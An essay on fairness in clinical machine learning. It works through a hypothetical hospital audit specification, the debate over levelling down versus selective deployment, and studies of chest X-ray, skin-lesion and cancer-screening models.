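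*What makes clinical machine learning fair?* (2025) bases its framework on the practical problems of building clinical models. In this framework, what fairness requires depends on both what is ethically justifiable and what is technically feasible. This keeps developers from promising to satisfy every metric at once. But the approach is risky, because a gap that nobody can close may still be a good reason not to use a model for some patients.

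Roy and colleagues choose the metric by the harm each kind of error causes. For a model that predicts readmission, they would compare missed cases, because a missed patient goes home without support, while a false alarm mainly uses up staff time. This is a good way to choose a metric, but home-care nurses have limited time. If a model raises many false alarms in one group, the visits those patients receive aren't available to anyone else.

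Few published studies make these choices clear enough for others to use. Alluhaibi (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, reviewed 87 publications, and only seven described monitoring fairness after a model came into use. Only five of the studies that reported original results defined their measures clearly enough to compare, and those measures were too different to combine. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* describes a similar mixture of measures in research on language models. Alluhaibi recommends stating the fairness target, the tolerance and the decision threshold explicitly.

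### A worked specification

A hypothetical hospital has enough nurses to visit 2,000 patients a year at home in the week after discharge. Ward staff now choose the patients, and managers are considering using a model instead. The managers are worried about patients who need an interpreter, whose notes are often shorter. Before the audit, a group of clinicians, managers and patients agrees on the following specification.

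| Entry | What the hospital specifies | Can data settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Which 2,000 patients get a visit | No, though data can show whether visits help |
| Moral standard | Patients with equal need should have about the same chance of a visit, and no group should do worse than it does now | No |
| Groups | Patients who need an interpreter, and all others | Partly: data can show who has missed out before, but not which groups matter morally |
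| Need | Two clinicians judge it from records and an interview a month later, without knowing whom the model or staff chose | Partly: data can show how often the clinicians agree, but not what should count as need |
| Current care | Ward staff's choices for the same patients, with the same total number of visits | Yes |
| Metric | The share of patients in need who are chosen | No, though data determine its value |
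| Tolerated gap | 5 percentage points | No |
| Evidence required | Pass if the whole 95% interval for the gap is below 5 points, fail if it is all above, otherwise inconclusive | No, though data determine the interval |
| Settings | The software version, precision and threshold that the hospital will use, run twice | Yes, for whether the results repeat |

People are most likely to later dispute the entries that data can't settle. Strict egalitarians and prioritarians, for example, would disagree about how large a gap to tolerate. The rule about evidence is a value judgement too. If a hospital required proof of a gap before acting, patients would bear the risk of a mistake. If it required proof of equality instead, that risk would fall on the model's developers and on anyone the model could have helped sooner.

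During a silent trial, the reviewers identify 300 patients in need in each group. To find that many, they have to review a much larger share of the patients who need interpreters.

| | Need an interpreter | All others |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in need | 300 | 300 |
| Chosen by ward staff | 165 (55%) | 210 (70%) |
| Chosen by the model | 201 (67%) | 225 (75%) |

For patients who need interpreters, the model meets the part of the standard about current care. It found 66 of these patients whom staff had missed and missed 30 whom staff had found. This is a net gain of 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 6 to 18. The gain for other patients was 5 points, but the hospital would need the same two counts for those patients to know how certain that figure is.

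The gap between the groups fell from 15 points to 8, but the 95% interval for the 8-point gap runs from about 1 to 15 points. The result is inconclusive because this interval includes the tolerated gap of 5 points. It would still be inconclusive with a tolerance of 10 points, which is also within the interval.

If the true gap is 8 points, showing that it exceeds 5 would require about 1,750 patients in need in each group. If the hospital took a year to find the first 300 who needed an interpreter, it would take nearly six years to find 1,750.

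## Whether to deploy a system that works better for some patients

A hospital whose audit finds a gap between groups, or can't rule one out, still has to decide whether to use the model. Many hospitals will face this decision. In the studies Alluhaibi reviewed, the sensitivity of chest X-ray models differed by 6 to 28 percentage points between groups defined by sex, age or race.

One answer is that nobody should use a medical system until it works equally well for every group. Bellibatlu and colleagues build a version of this requirement into their tests, which a model fails if its performance differs too much between subgroups. The requirement matters because, as *AI without representation is just inequity at scale* points out, a high average score can hide errors that delay care for groups already at greater risk of medical neglect.

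### The argument for waiting

Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If a system works less well for one group of patients, using it wrongs that group.
2. A hospital shouldn't wrong some patients in order to help others.
3. A hospital has to use a system for all its patients or for none of them.
4. So a hospital shouldn't use a system until it works equally well for every group.

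Imagine a cancer screening programme that serves two groups, each with 100 cancers to find. Radiologists working alone find 75 in each group. A new tool would find 90 in Group A and 80 in Group B. Its developers could make its performance equal across the groups by degrading it so that it finds only 80 in Group A. Assume that every option produces the same number of false alarms.

| | Group A | Group B | Total found |
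|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the tool | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| Use it for everyone | 90 | 80 | 170 |
| Degrade it, then use it for everyone | 80 | 80 | 160 |

Using the tool does not seem to wrong Group B, which gains five diagnoses. The premise that a gap wrongs the worse-served group depends on comparing the two groups, but patients in Group B have more reason to compare the tool with the care they would otherwise get. The developers may have wronged Group B by collecting too little data about it. If they could easily have collected more, that is a good reason to make them improve the tool, but not to deny Group B five diagnoses in the meantime.

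The requirement would also approve a tool that found only 70 cancers in each group, fewer than the radiologists find.

Now suppose the tool finds only 70 cancers in Group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the tool | 75 | 75 | 150 |
| Use it for everyone | 90 | 70 | 160 |
| Use it for Group A only | 90 | 75 | 165 |

Using the tool for everyone still finds more cancers than withholding it, but Group B now loses five diagnoses while Group A gains 15. The premise against wronging some patients to help others is a strong reason not to use the tool for everyone. But the hospital can respect that premise by using the tool only for Group A and having radiologists continue to read Group B's scans. The all-or-none premise is false in this case, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

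Another problem is that a system may never perform equally well for all patients. Older patients often have several illnesses at once, which can make their X-rays harder to read. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, give this as an example of a gap that might be clinically justified, and advise that "Not all gaps need to be corrected". When a condition is more common in one group than another, an imperfect model also can't be equal on every metric, so a rule that requires equality has to specify which metrics it covers.

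### The levelling-down objection

Degrading the tool to 80 in both groups is levelling down. Strict egalitarians, who object to any inequality, have to prefer the degraded tool to the original, although it misses ten more cancers in Group A and finds no more in Group B. The levelling-down objection is that the degraded tool can't be better in any respect, because it is better for nobody.

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) discuss several egalitarian replies. The most common comes from moderate egalitarians, who can say that the degraded tool is better in one respect but much worse overall. This gives the right practical answer, but it still implies that something is better about missing ten more cancers, which critics find strange. The philosopher Campbell Brown replies that these critics need to explain what they mean by "better in a respect".

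Thomas Christiano and Will Braynen revise the principle of equality itself, so that an outcome in which everyone is better off ranks above one in which everyone is worse off. Under their version, the original tool ranks above the radiologists because both groups gain. The implications for degrading the tool are less clear, because Group B does equally well either way.

Other egalitarians object to inequality because it affects how people live together. If patients in Group B learn that the hospital's new tool works much better for others, they may feel that the hospital values them less. That is a real harm, but levelling down can be more insulting. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all, and the US Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971. Black residents could easily tell that the city thought less of them, even though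 the pools were closed to everyone.

Levelling down can also be used to force change. Benton County in Oregon once suspended all marriage licences while the courts considered whether same-sex couples could marry, and many gay and lesbian residents saw this as support. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that developers could similarly lower a model's performance for an advantaged group, so that nobody can profitably deploy it until it works for others too. The comparison is weak for cancer screening, because couples in Oregon could marry later, while a patient whose cancer goes unnoticed may die.

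The strongest argument for levelling down applies to goods that people compete for. A college that spends lavishly on men's football may have to cut that budget to fund women's teams fairly. Accuracy is different, because finding a cancer in Group A doesn't make one in Group B harder to find.

### What happens when developers enforce equality

Common methods for making models fair can automatically make a cancer test worse for some patients, which few developers would do on purpose. A model can meet a requirement for equal sensitivity whether that sensitivity is high or low, and developers usually choose the most accurate model that meets it. Closing a gap with the least loss of accuracy means changing the predictions the model is least sure about in both groups, which raises sensitivity in one group and lowers it in the other.

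Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits on income and credit data. The toolkits' methods achieved equality partly by helping the disadvantaged group and partly by harming the other group. Developers often report only the size of the gap, which doesn't show who gained and who lost.

One proposal is to set a minimum rate for every group, such as a sensitivity of at least 80%, instead of requiring equal rates. Developers then can't satisfy the rule by lowering one group's results. On the income data, a minimum rate raised women's share of favourable predictions to the level that the standard method had reached, without reducing men's, so the men's losses under the standard method were unnecessary. This is harder when places are limited, because a hospital with 100 places can't give one group more without giving another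 fewer. It also tends to reduce overall accuracy more if developers insist on full equality.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines the two ideas by requiring both equality and a floor for each group, which makes levelling down impossible. If the floors in the screening example were the 90 and 80 that the tool already achieves, both groups would need an equal result of at least 90. The tool can't do this, so although the rule would protect Group A from a worse tool, it could leave both groups without one.

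The medical evidence is more worrying than the income example. Zhang and colleagues trained chest X-ray models with nine methods on two large datasets. Some of the methods penalised a model for having different error rates in different groups. As the penalty increased, the gaps closed, but in every group the models became worse at separating healthy from sick patients and their predicted risks became less accurate. The methods designed to help the worst-served group did no better than simple data balancing, in which each group appears equally often during training.

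Errors in the labels may have caused part of the original gap. A program had read the radiologists' reports and marked which patients had no abnormality. When a radiologist checked 1,200 of the reports marked as showing no abnormality, only 64% described a clear X-ray, and the labels were least accurate for patients over 80. A model forced to perform equally across patient groups on these labels could still be less accurate for some groups when judged by their actual conditions.

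*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports better results on images from the hospital where a model was trained. For one standard model that detects an enlarged heart, the share of cases missed differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Several methods closed this gap with little loss of overall performance, although in some tasks the fairer models were worse on other measures, such as calibration.

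The improvement often didn't carry over to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a demographic trait. In five of them, models with smaller gaps at the original hospital tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. In three more, fairness at one site was only weakly related to fairness at another.

In one case, a model trained on Stanford's X-rays wrongly cleared ill women and ill men at almost the same rate. On X-rays from a Boston hospital, that rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women but only 0.8 for men. A hospital that bought the model for its fairness at Stanford would have missed this gap. Models that internally encoded less information about patients' age, sex or race tended to be fairer at new sites.

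Research from 2025 and 2026 makes levelling down look less inevitable, but developers still can't count on avoiding it. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared more than a dozen training methods on seven image datasets, including two of skin lesions. The table shows results for one of the skin datasets, split by patients' age. Each score is the chance, in percent, that the model rates a malignant lesion as more suspicious than a benign one. The better-served group's scores are calculated by adding the published gap to the other group's score.

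| Training method | Worse-served age group | Better-served age group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, carefully tuned | 84.7 | 88.8 | 4.1 |
| Penalty for unequal results | 82.6 | 85.6 | 3.1 |
| A different way of sampling the training images | 86.5 | 89.5 | 3.0 |

The last two methods produced almost the same gap, but one made both groups worse off and the other made both better off. Anyone who saw only the gap would think they were equally good. On three of the seven datasets, however, the sampling method left both groups worse off than standard training did.

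The most dependable method, which wasn't designed for fairness, randomly alters the training images to make them more varied. It harmed neither group on any of the seven datasets. On the dataset in the table, it widened the gap to 5.0 because only the better-served group gained. Under an equal-performance requirement, this result would count as worse than the original, even though neither group's performance fell.

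Two other recent studies give less reason for optimism. In *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026), a stronger penalty for unequal errors barely changed a chest X-ray model's overall performance, but it also did little to improve fairness. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), which doesn't use medical data, reports a clear case of levelling down. Adjusting a model's thresholds to equalise its errors lowered accuracy by 13.3 points both overall and in the worst-served group, and by a similar amount in every subgroup.

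### The case for selective deployment

If developers can't yet make a tool work well for everyone, they can release it only for the groups it serves well. Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024), in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, compare this with two alternatives: delaying release until the tool works for everyone, or releasing it to everyone once it works for most patients. Vandersluis works at both Oxford and GSK.ai, part of the drug company GSK.

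A model from the University of Cambridge predicts how women with breast cancer will do under different treatments. It draws on the records of almost a million women, and the researchers offered it only for women. In the United States, about 100 women develop breast cancer for every man who does, so there is much less data about men, and hormonal differences make it risky to apply women's results to them. Delaying the model would have denied women a benefit without helping men. Including the few available male records could have harmed men and perhaps made the predictions worse for women too.

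Melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, is similar in some ways. About 30 light-skinned Americans have it for every dark-skinned American who does. Google's DermAssist app, released in Europe in 2021, assesses photographs of skin problems. Of the 16,530 examples used to train the underlying model to recognize 26 conditions, only 46 came from people with the darkest skin type. Google said it gathered more data before the launch. Vandersluis and Savulescu could find no public figures on how well the app works in practice, so their conclusion is conditional.

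If the app gives dark-skinned people more false alarms but gets more of their melanomas treated, it may benefit them overall. Google should then offer it to everyone and report its accuracy separately for each group. If it does dark-skinned people more harm than good, there is a strong case for offering it only to light-skinned people while Google urgently collects more data.

When one group is much smaller, the total number of cancers found barely reflects the harm to it. Suppose there are 3,000 cancers in Group A and 100 in Group B, and the tool again finds 90% and 70%. Using the tool for everyone finds 2,770 cancers, and using it only for Group A finds 2,775. A company looking at totals would hardly notice the difference, but using the tool for everyone still misses five more cancers in Group B, as before. Vandersluis and Savulescu reject treating these patients as "collateral damage",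 and their objection doesn't depend on the total.

### Objections to leaving a group out

Giving a new tool to light-skinned patients first could prolong the neglect of dark-skinned patients, or appear to. Dark-skinned Americans have often had worse access to medical care, and medical researchers have abused some of them, as in the Tuskegee syphilis study.

Vandersluis and Savulescu agree that worse-off patients should have priority, but they follow the philosopher Derek Parfit in thinking large enough benefits to others can outweigh that priority. They also distinguish the tool from emergency care, because a hospital can decide to open its emergency room to everyone but can't create an accurate melanoma model if the data don't exist.

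They admit that this distinction isn't sharp, since the data may be missing because nobody tried hard enough to collect them. Much of their case depends on an assumption they make for the sake of argument, that Google couldn't fix the problem quickly by spending more money. If a company that rich could have gathered the images in a year, the lack of data would be an excuse, and the company would bear much of the blame for the exclusion. But the deaths of light-skinned patients that a delay could cause would still count.

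Small groups might also never be included, because developers may not find it worthwhile. Vandersluis and Savulescu accept that for some very rare patients no safe model may be possible. For others, they think developers should collect data even when it costs more per patient, and governments should help where companies can't afford it. In the meantime, excluded patients should get easier and cheaper access to doctors trained to recognise their condition.

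*Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled cancer screening* (Abdulrahman and Trengove, 2025) responds to selective deployment by arguing for levelling up, partly because collecting more varied data can take years or even decades. A hospital could level up by using the time the tool saves radiologists on Group A's scans to give every Group B scan a second reading. If this raised the number of cancers found in Group B from 75 to 82, the hospital would find 172 in all, more than under any other option for the weaker tool. The patients left out of the deployment would also gain something from it.

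A more practical objection is that a developer who can already sell a tool for the majority has less reason to make it work as well for everyone else. Suppose each group has 100 cancers a year, and an improved version could find 85 of those in Group B. The table shows how many cancers the programme would find over five years.

| | Group A | Group B | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay for everyone, improved version after two years | 420 | 405 | 825 |
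| Use for Group A, improved version after two years | 450 | 405 | 855 |
| Use for Group A, no improved version within five years | 450 | 375 | 825 |

If selective deployment doesn't slow improvements to the tool, it finds 30 more cancers than delay and leaves no one worse off. If it removes the developer's motive to improve the tool, it finds no more cancers in total than delay, with 30 more diagnoses in Group A and 30 fewer in Group B. Anyone who gives priority to Group B would then prefer delay. But delay could also lead the developer to abandon the tool, because it would bring in no income.

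Vandersluis and Savulescu want regulators to check that there is a good scientific reason for a limited release, and that the developer carries out its plan for the other groups on time. A promise alone would be too weak, so regulators could make approval expire unless the developer collects an agreed amount of data by a fixed date.

Group categories are also crude. A breast cancer model might work poorly for very young women or trans women as well as for men, and a hospital may not know which combinations of traits make it less accurate. Choosing patients by the cause of the errors can work better. Suppose half of Group B's cancers are on clear scans and half on scans with dense tissue. On the clear scans, the tool finds 42 and the radiologists 38. On the dense ones, the tool finds 28 and the radiologists 37. Using the tool only for the clear scans would find 79 of Group B's cancers, compared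 with 75 if the hospital left out the whole group.

Software can also try to detect patients who are unlike those in the training data and refer them to a doctor. Vandersluis and Savulescu warn that these methods aren't yet reliable enough for many high-stakes uses. *Generalization* adds that such a system could keep sending people from the same marginalised groups to a doctor instead of assessing them, because they are missing from the data. Vandersluis and Savulescu think a hospital should wait to deploy a tool if it has no workable way to identify the patients the tool would harm.

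Finally, people who learn that a tool won't be used on them may lose trust in the hospital. Vandersluis and Savulescu reply that developers should openly explain why they left a group out and when they expect to include it. They also suggest that people who distrust medical research might be relieved to see a tool proven on others first. This is a guess, and some people could reasonably feel insulted. But a hospital that quietly used a tool it knew missed more of their cancers would probably lose more trust once they found out.

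### Facts that would change the decision

The decision depends most on the quality of current care. If radiologists found only 65 cancers in Group B, a tool that found 70 would be an improvement, and the hospital should offer it to everyone. The same is true where there are no radiologists and the alternative is no screening. The comparison can change over time. If the hospital cut its radiology staff because the tool now read Group A's scans, the remaining radiologists might find fewer than 75 of Group B's cancers.

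The hospital also needs to know how certain the figures are. If it tested the tool on only 100 cancers in Group B and the tool found 70, the true rate could plausibly be from 61% to 79%, so the tool might be better than the radiologists. A silent trial in Group B would give the hospital more evidence before it decided.

The length of the delay matters because Group A would miss 15 diagnoses for each year the hospital waits. If an improved version will be ready in two months, the hospital might accept two or three missed diagnoses to avoid dividing its patients. But if the data will take ten years to collect, Group A would miss 150.

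It also matters which group has to wait. Women are disadvantaged in many ways compared with men, so holding back the Cambridge model for the sake of equality would have delayed help for the group with the stronger claim to priority. In the melanoma case, selective deployment makes the disadvantaged group wait, so developers owe it more in return. Vandersluis and Savulescu limit their argument to diseases that are rare in the excluded group. Leaving darker-skinned people out of a diabetes tool would be much harder to justify, because diabetes is especially common among them and developers have plenty of opportunities to collect data from them.

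As in the retinopathy case, limited treatment capacity could leave Group B worse off even though the tool finds more of its cancers. If surgeons could promptly treat only 150 of the 170 patients whose cancers the better version of the tool finds, and chose them at random, about 71 would come from Group B, down from 75 with the radiologists alone. The hospital could prevent this by expanding surgical capacity or reserving places for Group B.
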